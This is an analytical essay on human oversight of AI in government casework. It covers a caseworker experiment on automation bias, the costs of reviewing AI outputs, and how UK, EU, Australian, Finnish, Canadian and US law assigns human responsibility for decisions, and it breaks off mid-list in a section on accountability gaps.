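*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run between May and July 2025, with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, an American benefit for low-income households. The questions were based on errors that government auditors often find. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a suggestion that looked as if a chatbot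 were typing it. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were right.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because the questions were hard, but caseworkers did worse when its suggestions were wrong. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38% right. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it by about 35. On the easy questions, which about three-quarters of caseworkers working alone answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers therefore gave up answers they would probably have got right on their own.

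These figures imply that a chatbot must be right more often on easy questions to do more good than harm. Across all 35 questions, it would need to be right only about a third of the time (18 ÷ (18 + 35) = 0.34). On the easy ones, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by only about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 50, so the chatbot would need to be right about 83% of the time. The 83% estimate is rough because only four of the questions were easy, but it suggests that an office could lose accuracy by using a mediocre chatbot for routine questions its staff already answer well.

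Caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not vary noticeably with the chatbot's quality.

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite failure. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time answered only 76% of the questions correctly, so they must have rejected correct suggestions on about a fifth of them. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and blame a lack of trust. This failure matters more as AI systems improve, because reviewers have more correct outputs to wrongly reject.

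The experiment was harder than real work because caseworkers were asked not to look anything up, so they could not search for contrary evidence. But they were also under less pressure than usual, with no client waiting and no manager to answer to. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, so the suggestions saved almost no time.

### Why some reviewers do better

| | Evidence besides the AI's output | Cost of disagreeing | Result |
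|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | An interview, but little time to consider it | Fear of supervisors | Under 1% of profiles overridden |
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the family's records | Supervisor's approval for the highest scores | 43% of mistaken labels rejected |
| Colorado teams | The new allegation and the family's records | None | Fewer injury admissions |
| Los Angeles caseworkers | Their own knowledge only | None | Accuracy fell by 18 points after wrong suggestions |

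The two child-protection agencies gave workers information that the model lacked, and the workers had practice using it. Los Angeles caseworkers had no source to check. Polish clerks had met the person, but they lacked the time to think about the case and had little to gain from disagreeing. An obstacle to overriding does not seem to decide the outcome on its own, since Allegheny's workers also faced one and still rejected a third of the mandatory labels.

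Familiarity with the task also matters. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks they knew well. The count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size, but the pattern fits the Los Angeles results. Caseworkers there had four years' experience on average, but they cover many benefits and said only about half the questions resembled their day-to-day work. More years in the job made little difference to their scores.

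How well officials catch AI errors may also depend partly on the kind of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias used problems with a knowable answer, such as a fault in a cockpit, while most research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, used forecasts of what people will do. Someone asked to predict a child's future knows that any forecast can be wrong, while a confident statement of a benefit rule sounds like a fact. If so, officials may be less guarded with a policy chatbot than with a risk score, even though they could check the chatbot's answer by looking up the rule and have no such way to check a prediction.

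Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters most. The studies also used measures that are not directly comparable, such as override rates, drops in test scores and falls in hospital admissions. Some of the apparent difference between good and bad reviewers may come from these different measures.

Allegheny's workers had learned to screen calls before they had the tool's scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well. An agency that tests its reviewers in a tool's first year may therefore get a better result than it would ten years later.

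### When errors become rare

Even good reviewers become expensive as AI improves. Suppose an official spends two minutes checking each of 1,000 AI outputs and catches half of the errors. The checking takes about 33 hours regardless of how many errors there are, so the time spent per error caught is:

minutes per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

The table values the official's time at £30 an hour.

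| AI error rate | Errors | Caught | Missed | Checking time per catch | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | £50 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 hours 40 minutes | £200 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 66 hours 40 minutes | £2,000 |

When the error rate falls from 4% to 1%, catching each error costs four times as much. Citizens are still better off, because officials miss five errors instead of 20. The check can still be worth its cost. A claimant wrongly denied PIP's standard daily living rate loses about £380 in five weeks, which is more than the £200 it costs to catch an error at the 1% rate. At 0.1%, the check is worth its cost only if the wrong denial would otherwise last about six months.

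These figures assume that reviewers stay as alert when they find one error in every 200 cases as when they find one in every 50. If they catch only a quarter of the errors at the 1% rate, the cost per error caught doubles to £400. Two minutes per check is also optimistic when an output is based on a long source. Decision-makers in the asylum pilot spent about 49 minutes on each transcript even with a summary, and at that pace 1,000 checks would take more than 800 hours.

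The calculation also leaves out correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake. Suppose they wrongly change 1% of them. At a 4% error rate, they remove 20 errors and add about 10, so the review is still worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, they remove five and add about 10, leaving the department with about 15 errors instead of the 10 it would have had without review. The Los Angeles caseworkers wrongly changed far more than 1% of correct suggestions, although they were working without reference material.

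A department therefore needs to know what share of AI errors its reviewers catch and what share of correct outputs they wrongly change. It can't work out either figure from the number of overrides alone. If officials override 1% of outputs, they might be correcting every error, or they might be changing correct outputs and missing the errors.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm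 at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion a year earlier. Every model makes mistakes and every system can have technical faults, so they want designers to strengthen people's ability to find and correct errors. On this view, weak reviewers should get better information and more freedom rather than be removed, because without them nobody would be there to catch faulty scores like those in Allegheny. The Colorado trial has since added stronger evidence that people with a tool can do better than people without one.

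The evidence supports Green about rules that merely require a person to be present. In Poland, a person could reject the profile with a button in every case, but this made little visible difference. Green's claim about what people can do is too pessimistic if it extends to the child-protection workers, who used their considerable relevant knowledge. But their success is weak evidence that a rushed official would catch errors in a summary or a policy chatbot's answers, because the conditions that helped them may be missing. An agency that relies on human review should have to show that its reviewers catch errors in its own cases, a requirement both sides could accept.

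Green is also right that reviewing individual cases is poorly suited to catching some faults. Poland's scoring rules assessed women differently from men and made single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third profile. A clerk who sees one person at a time can hardly detect such a pattern. The national audit office found it, and the human rights commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then agreed to scrap the system by the end of 2019, about five years after it began sorting people.

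## What the law lets officials delegate

An office needs legal authority to give a task to software, even if its reviewers catch most AI errors. Legislation usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister, and judges expect that person to exercise it unless the law allows somebody else to. What AI may do therefore depends on which task counts as exercising the power. Most legal systems treat the final decision as that task and require a responsible human to be involved in it or in a later review. They require much less for earlier tasks such as summarising the file, whether a person or software does them.

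### Officials who decide for ministers

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a factory from Carltona, a food company. The company objected that an official had made the decision and the minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. A minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would also have to answer for that.

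Under the Carltona principle, officials can use a minister's power in the minister's name, so a caseworker can decide a claim that legislation assigns to the Secretary of State. Lawyers distinguish this from delegation in the strict sense, because the official receives no separate power.

Antonia Romeo, the head of the Civil Service, reaffirmed the principle on 10 November 2026 in a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*. She called it "the core principle under which the Civil Service operates today" and summarised it as meaning that there is no distinction between officials' decisions and ministers' decisions.

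The Carltona principle, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, does not cover every decision. *R v Adams* (2020) concerned a 1973 order, made by a junior minister, that detained a man in Northern Ireland without trial. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State should have considered the order personally. It relied on the wording of the legislation, the gravity of a power to detain someone for a potentially limitless period, and the lack of evidence that the work would have overburdened the Secretary of State. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed the man's two convictions for trying to escape. Lord Kerr also doubted that courts should presume the principle applies unless Parliament excludes it.

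The principle applies to central government. Local councils instead rely on the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council delegate a function to a committee, an officer or another council, and does not mention software.

Romeo is leading a review of the Civil Service that could reopen some of this. The review's terms of reference cover AI, accountabilities and reporting lines, and the Service's basis in statute (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review*). It is due to report before summer 2027.

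### Whether the principle covers software

Lord Greene's practical argument applies to software at least as well as to officials, since departments still have more cases than ministers could read. His argument about accountability is harder to apply to software. A minister can answer to Parliament for software as for any other equipment, but in Carltona Lord Greene also assumed that a responsible official would decide the case on the minister's behalf, and Parliament can ask about that official's seniority and competence.

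In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) warned that nobody can assume Carltona extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person permits "delegation" to a machine. He thinks a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to use an automated system to make decisions. The answer may be straightforward where AI assists a person who actively makes each decision, but it is less clear where a person only monitors the system and takes no part in individual cases.

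Parliament has sometimes passed statutes that allow computers to do officials' work. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points to section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows computers to make benefit decisions. An officer must be responsible for the computer's operation but need not look at any particular claim. The Finance Act 2020 similarly allows the tax authority to use a computer for things that tax law requires an officer to do. Taxpayers had been challenging penalties on the ground that no officer had issued the notices.

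These statutes suggest that Carltona alone may not be enough, although Parliament often legislates just to remove doubt. Academics and practitioners disagree about how well the older law will cope. David Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, argues that Carltona cannot manage the problems created when algorithms make, or help to make, decisions in a minister's name. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, observes that the rule against delegation has already become permissive, and questions whether it still suits public bodies that use algorithms. British judges would probably be more willing to accept software for a routine renewal than for a deportation, because *Adams* makes the seriousness of the consequences relevant.

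### What the signing official has to know

Ministers relied on summaries long before AI, and courts have worked out when relying on one makes a decision unlawful. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had approved a land grant based on a departmental brief that left out a mining company's submissions about a uranium deposit on the land. The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid because the minister had to take the submissions into account and could not do so without knowing about them.

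The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. It held that a minister may rely on a brief and need not know everything in the department's files, but the brief must include whatever the law requires the minister to consider. The court refused to treat facts known only to officials as known to the minister.

By analogy, an official may use an AI summary, but a fact left unread in the transcript does not count as considered. This supports the advice barristers gave Open Rights Group that asylum officials must consider the original evidence. The analogy is imperfect, because a court might expect more reading from a caseworker deciding one claim than from a minister running a whole department.

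An official can also delegate a decision unlawfully by always following someone else's advice. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a housing minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A team that always adopted an AI's recommendations would be open to the same challenge.

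Sales combines these points into a test for lawful use of AI where an official has discretion. The official must be able to show that they exercised meaningful, not just token, oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The last condition is hard to meet when the purpose of using AI is to reduce how much the official has to read. Sales suggests that AI might be more suitable for triage, raising "red flags" that a person then examines.

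People usually enforce these duties through judicial review, in which a court examines how a public body reached its decision. Claimants must normally apply promptly and within three months. Sales points out that someone who cannot see how a system works may struggle to build a case in that time, and he would like courts to extend the deadline more readily.

### A letter without a decision

In 2014, an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request entered some information into a template, and the system produced and sent a letter that the official had not read. The letter contained an offer to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time.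 The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided whether to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only part of it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia sided with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter, but held that a decision requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay but had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision about the interest. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal.

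Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that the idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. He warned that under the majority's approach an agency could disown its own letter by pointing to a difference between what the official thought and what the letter said. The bank that lent Pintarich the money might also suffer.

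The majority considered the facts unusual and such situations unlikely to arise often. That was more plausible in 2018, when letters came from fixed templates, than it is now, when an official can send a fluent AI draft after a quick glance. An agency that wanted to avoid honouring a mistaken award could argue that nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. It would usually have to prove this, and the official's evidence would be important. A person refused by a fully automated system could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody had decided their case.

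The ruling does not bind British courts, and even in Australia the majority accepted that its general statement might not apply to every issue. Australian legislation can remove the problem by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision, as the Business Names Registration Act 2011 does. Where no such law exists, Kerr's test protects citizens better, because they can rely on what the agency sent them without having to find out what an official was thinking.

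### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception.

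The word "solely" gives agencies less room than it seems to for avoiding the article by having an official sign whatever the computer produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that option in its first ruling on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score, it explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the bank chose whether to lend.

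The CJEU ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' reason for refusing to treat the score as a "preparatory act". Doing so would have left a gap in protection, because three parties were involved and only the bank would have made an identifiable decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it. In a 2025 case, the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles an agency actually applied to their data.

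The ruling could apply to much government work. Under SCHUFA, a court would probably treat a profile like those in Poland's job centres as the decision, even though clerks could override it, because they almost never did. The argument would be weaker for a tool whose users disagreed with it as often as Allegheny's hotline workers did. The CJEU did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. An agency that keeps no record of overrides would struggle to prove that its officials decided independently.

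The law is less clear about a model that selects benefit claims for review. Officials still decide whether each claim is correct, so the answer depends on whether being selected affects a claimant significantly enough. A request for one bank statement probably does not, but a review that stops payments for weeks might.

Summaries fit the ruling worst of all. A score points towards an outcome, so a court can check how often officials followed it. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official refuses the claim, the court has no recommendation to compare with the decision. Many government tools also differ from SCHUFA's because the same agency prepares the material and makes the decision. The claimant then knows whom to ask for an explanation, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. But the agency still has to show that its official did more than adopt the output.

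### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes some uses as high-risk, including tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or examine asylum applications. Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight of these high-risk systems.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

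- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as a benefits agency. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the agency generally has to tell them. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) argues that the two articles should bind developers and deployers together, because oversight requires both a system that can be overridden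 and a person competent to override it. He acknowledges that the courts have not yet confirmed this reading.

Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could train its staff about automation bias, give them authority to override the system and still allow them only two minutes per file. The duty to provide "support" might cover time, but the Act doesn't specify whether it does.

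These duties do not yet apply to most government systems. Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for uses such as benefits and asylum by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2028. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and complains that the 2026 changes only delayed its requirements. Someone who wants stronger oversight could make the same complaint, since the duties stay the same and claimants wait longer for them to apply.

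The Act exempts a tool for a listed use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm. A tool can qualify by doing "a preparatory task", doing a narrow procedural task, or polishing work a person has already finished. The Act's introductory text mentions file-handling tools that index, search or process text. The provider has to document why the exception applies. The exception does not cover tools that profile people, meaning that they use people's data to evaluate things such as their health, behaviour or reliability.

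A fraud score would therefore remain high-risk. An interview summary might not, if the provider could argue that condensing what an applicant said involves no evaluation of the applicant. That argument is weak where officials depend on the summary, because under the Act it also matters whether the tool materially influences the outcome. Much will depend on whether regulators judge tools by how providers describe them or by how officials use them.

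### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but the UK test could lead to much the same result where an official merely approves a score.

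EU law starts from a right not to be subject to such decisions, whereas the UK now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. In an ordinary case, UK law may therefore not require a human to be involved until someone complains.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health, religion and political opinions. An organisation that relies on such data needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that provides for the decision. PIP and asylum claims nearly always contain sensitive data. DWP could cite the 1998 Act as its legal authority to use computers, but it would still have to meet the other conditions.

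The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers do so through regulations. The data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, gives the fullest practical account. Under this guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Having someone routinely apply the system's output is not enough. Sales's test for discretion is almost the same, so a department that meets one standard will meet most of the other.

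The official term "automated decision-making" can mislead. Lexis+'s *AI and Automated Decision‑Making in UK Public Administration* notes that government guidance uses it for tools that support human judgement as well as for fully automated ones. The statutory safeguards are narrower. If a case manager reads an AI summary, considers it and then decides a claim, the 2025 Act gives the claimant no right to have a second person review the decision, although the claimant may have an ordinary right of appeal.

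### Finland, Canada and the United States

Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if the case needs no individual discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must apply rules that people drew up in advance from the relevant law, which excludes a model that learns rules from past cases. A companion law requires the authority to document the system, control its quality and formally approve its use.

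The person affected must normally be able to ask for a free review, which the authority may not automate. This review need not be available when the decision gives the person what they asked for. Finland thus identifies responsible humans without having one handle each routine case, which suits student grants better than disputed disability claims. However, the law covers only automated decisions, so it does not apply when an official decides with the help of an AI summary.

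Canada varies the human role with the stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers tools that make an administrative decision or a related assessment, including those that only assist an official. The department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels:

| Level | Typical effect of the decision | Human role |
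|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required in each case |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | None required in each case |
| III | High; hard to reverse | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |

This is close to the test for a single task, in which the value of checking depended on the loss from an error. Departments must also explain the decision and tell people how to challenge it. The directive's weakness is that it is an internal government policy, and departments assess their own systems.

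Canadian judges have paid little attention to how software prepares material for officials' decisions. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, software that assembles information for visa officers. The Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision, and it would apply the same test of reasonableness whether or not AI had contributed.

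Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

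The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, and claimants generally have to rely on older law in court. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v United States* (1936) that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence, but it allowed competent subordinates to sift and analyse that evidence first. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said judges should not probe the mental processes of the official who decided. American law thus requires officials to consider the evidence but makes it hard for claimants to prove that an official did not. An AI tool that summarises evidence fits easily into the subordinate's role, except that nobody can call it as a witness or rely on its competence as an official.

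### Where each regime puts the human

| Regime | Trigger | Human required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public law (Carltona) | An official uses a minister's power | A responsible official, or the minister in person for some grave powers | Judicial review, normally within three months |
| Australia (*Pintarich*) | A dispute over whether an agency made a decision | Someone who reaches a conclusion, unless a statute lets a computer decide | Judicial review, but an agency may be able to disown a letter |
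| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision, or a score on which the decision-maker relies heavily | Someone with real influence over the outcome, unless an exception applies | Explanation; human intervention and a chance to contest under the exceptions |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A high-risk use, unless an exception applies | A competent overseer with authority to override | Explanation of the AI's role; complaint to a regulator |
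| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Often none until the person asks | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Finland | An authority decides a case automatically | People who write the rules and approve the system; an official for any discretion | Free review by a human, unless the person got what they asked for |
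| Canada | A tool makes or supports a federal administrative decision | A human final decision at levels III and IV | Explanation and existing routes of challenge |
| US federal memorandum | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Suitable oversight of the system | Human review and appeal where appropriate |

Officials can delegate some tasks without anyone having to check the AI's work under any rule in the table. The main examples are searching policy, condensing a document, translating a letter and drafting reasons, provided that the tool does not score or profile anyone and an official then makes a real decision. Canada comes closest to covering these tasks, since its guidance on the directive includes systems that present information to a decision-maker, but the human it requires is the one who makes the final decision.

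A policy search may be the least regulated of these tasks. An asylum official can ask a chatbot about the treatment of a political party without entering any personal data, in which case data protection law hardly applies. The answer may still determine whether the official believes the applicant would be safe. If the answer is wrong, the applicant's best legal argument is that the official misunderstood the facts, but to make that argument, the applicant must first find out what answer the chatbot gave.

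Selection tools leave a different gap, which affects the people they do not select. A model that looks for underpaid claimants might miss someone whose benefit is £30 a week too low. That person has not been refused anything by an official and gets no letter to start the time limit for a challenge. The EU AI Act might eventually require someone to oversee the model as a whole, but the individual rights in the table are little use to claimants who do not know that a model was used and their case was missed.

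## Who answers when a decision is made in pieces

A claimant who learns of an error can usually challenge the decision, and someone then has to explain the error. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can impose consequences. This is easiest when one person knows what happened, has the power to change the decision and has a duty to explain it. When an office divides a case into tasks, the knowledge, power and duty often end up with different people.

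### One wrong decision and five people

In an invented PIP claim, a neurologist's letter mentions the claimant's seizures only on its last page. The supplier of the department's summarising tool has just updated the model, and the new version tends to drop details from the ends of long letters. The case manager relies on the summary, gives the claimant six points instead of eight and refuses the claim.

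| | What they know | What they can change | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case manager | What the summary contained, but not that the model had changed | This decision, but not the tool | The claimant, through the decision letter |
| Team manager | How many claims each official decides | The time officials have for each claim | Senior managers |
| System owner (the official who runs the tool) | How often summaries fail on average, but nothing about this claimant | The tool's instructions, and whether it stays in use | Senior managers and auditors |
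| Supplier | That the model changed | The model | The department, as far as the contract requires |
| Minister | Probably none of this | Policy and budgets, including whether to use AI at all | Parliament |

If the case manager had missed the seizures while reading the letters unaided, one person could explain the mistake. With the tool, nobody listed in the table can fully explain the refusal without information from someone else. The case manager still has the formal authority to decide, but people who have never heard of the claimant now hold some of the real authority.

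The department still has to defend the decision and could collect all five accounts, but an appeal gives it little reason to. The tribunal can read the neurologist's letter and award the eight points without asking why the summary left out the seizures. That claimant gets the money, but the tool keeps dropping the last pages of other people's letters.

### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

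In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a version of this difficulty as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, and to excuse those who acted under compulsion or in ignorance, unless they should have known better. He rejected blaming whoever is formally in charge, because this can punish people for things they could not have known or prevented. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because this ignores the differences between its members.

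On Thompson's account, delegating work in smaller pieces makes responsibility harder to trace because each split adds a contributor and lets the others claim ignorance more plausibly. Whether an official hands the task to a colleague, a contractor or a program makes little difference. The problem should also be fixable, with effort, if somebody keeps records and works through them.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in the 2004 article that introduced the term "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may do things that its maker never programmed and its operator could not foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either. For Matthias, the number of tasks matters less than the kind of system doing them. An office could give fifty tasks to rule-based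 software without creating a gap, yet create one by giving a single task to a system that learns. A language model that summarises letters does not usually learn while in use, but nobody can predict exactly what it will leave out, so a weaker form of the argument still applies.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that, in practice, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She drew on accidents in which attention settled on operators, such as pilots, who had limited control over automated systems. If her account applies to government, the official who signs a decision will take the blame. Splitting the work into smaller tasks and delegating more of them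 to AI would make this more unfair, because the official would still sign the decision but do less of the work behind it.

### Whether AI opens a real gap

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that there can be an accountability gap even when an AI system works exactly as designed, because many bad outcomes follow from choices about objectives, data and trade-offs that people made long before an official saw any output. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the expectation that a reviewer at the end of the process can secure accountability for those choices.

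Santoro imagines a city whose management system balances cost, environmental targets and performance. Investment gradually moves to neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded the most incidents, which leads them to record more. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system made the trade-offs. Residents complain to their elected representatives, who face the public only after the important choices have taken effect.

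The city is hypothetical, and people in it did make the important choices, including letting the system set some of its own objectives. So the example shows people being held accountable too late and in the wrong place, not a lack of anyone to blame. Santoro also overstates how much authority existing tools have. The article includes Allegheny County's child-abuse model among systems that function as delegated authority, but hotline workers there rejected about a third of its mandatory labels. The argument is much stronger for tools that choose which cases officials see.

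The opposite view is that no gap exists, because an institution chooses to deploy a system and so remains responsible for what the system does. This view has a good answer to Matthias, which is that errors nobody can predict individually often occur at a predictable rate. The Home Office could not have known which asylum summaries would leave out something important, but specialists in its pilot rejected 9% of them. A department that deploys a system knowing such a figure has accepted some errors, much as it does when it gives tired staff too many files.

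Part of the disagreement is about what accountability is for. If the department answers for the error, the claimant can get an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation. But this does not identify a person who deserves blame, and taxpayers fund any compensation. People who think serious harm calls for a culpable individual will still see a gap in accountability, while those who mainly want redress and fewer errors may not. For an ordinary benefit mistake, redress seems much more important than blame.

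Loi and Spielkamp's *Towards accountability in the use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* takes a position between these views. It calls delegation to computers "imperfect" when it spreads responsibility among many people, induces people to accept an output, or leads them to accept it through ignorance. The remedy it proposes is transparency, either to the public or to auditors. On this view, an office can widen or narrow the accountability gap.

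Gualdi and Cordella (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making*, doubt that the human part of a decision can be separated from the machine's. They argue that AI becomes entangled with the legal and administrative rules around it, and that the combination changes how an organisation decides. Their cases are UK Visas and Immigration and COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Until 2020, the British agency used software to rate visa applications red, amber or green. A red rating had no effect by itself, but office procedure gave red-rated applications more scrutiny. An auditor who examined only the software, or only the procedure, could have missed how the two worked together.

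This is good advice for investigators. Gualdi and Cordella's conclusion that the human and the machine share responsibility is less helpful, because a tribunal cannot question the machine or impose consequences on it. The people who wrote the procedure and chose the software can answer for the combination of human and machine.

### AI as part of the office's structure

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that modern AI is too general and too hard to inspect to be a simple tool, but deny that it can bear responsibility. Their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Bureaucracies can discipline officials because officials care about their pay, rank and freedom. A developer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but the developer, an operator or a hacker can also remove that response. Some philosophers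 have proposed censuring software by modifying or deleting it, but Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly and think neither act holds its target responsible.

One proposal is to treat AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, like its hierarchy or written procedures. An official can cite a procedure to justify a decision, and everyone understands that people wrote the procedure and chose to follow it. Under this proposal, AI outputs should have the same status.

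The danger, on this view, is an "ethics sink". This is a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have treated something as a moral agent when it cannot be one. For example, a department might answer a complaint by explaining that the AI made a mistake and has since been retrained. This sounds like an admission of responsibility, but it leaves out who chose the tool, who tested it and who should have noticed. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from the design of the technology and the institution, so offices can avoid them. They set three conditions:

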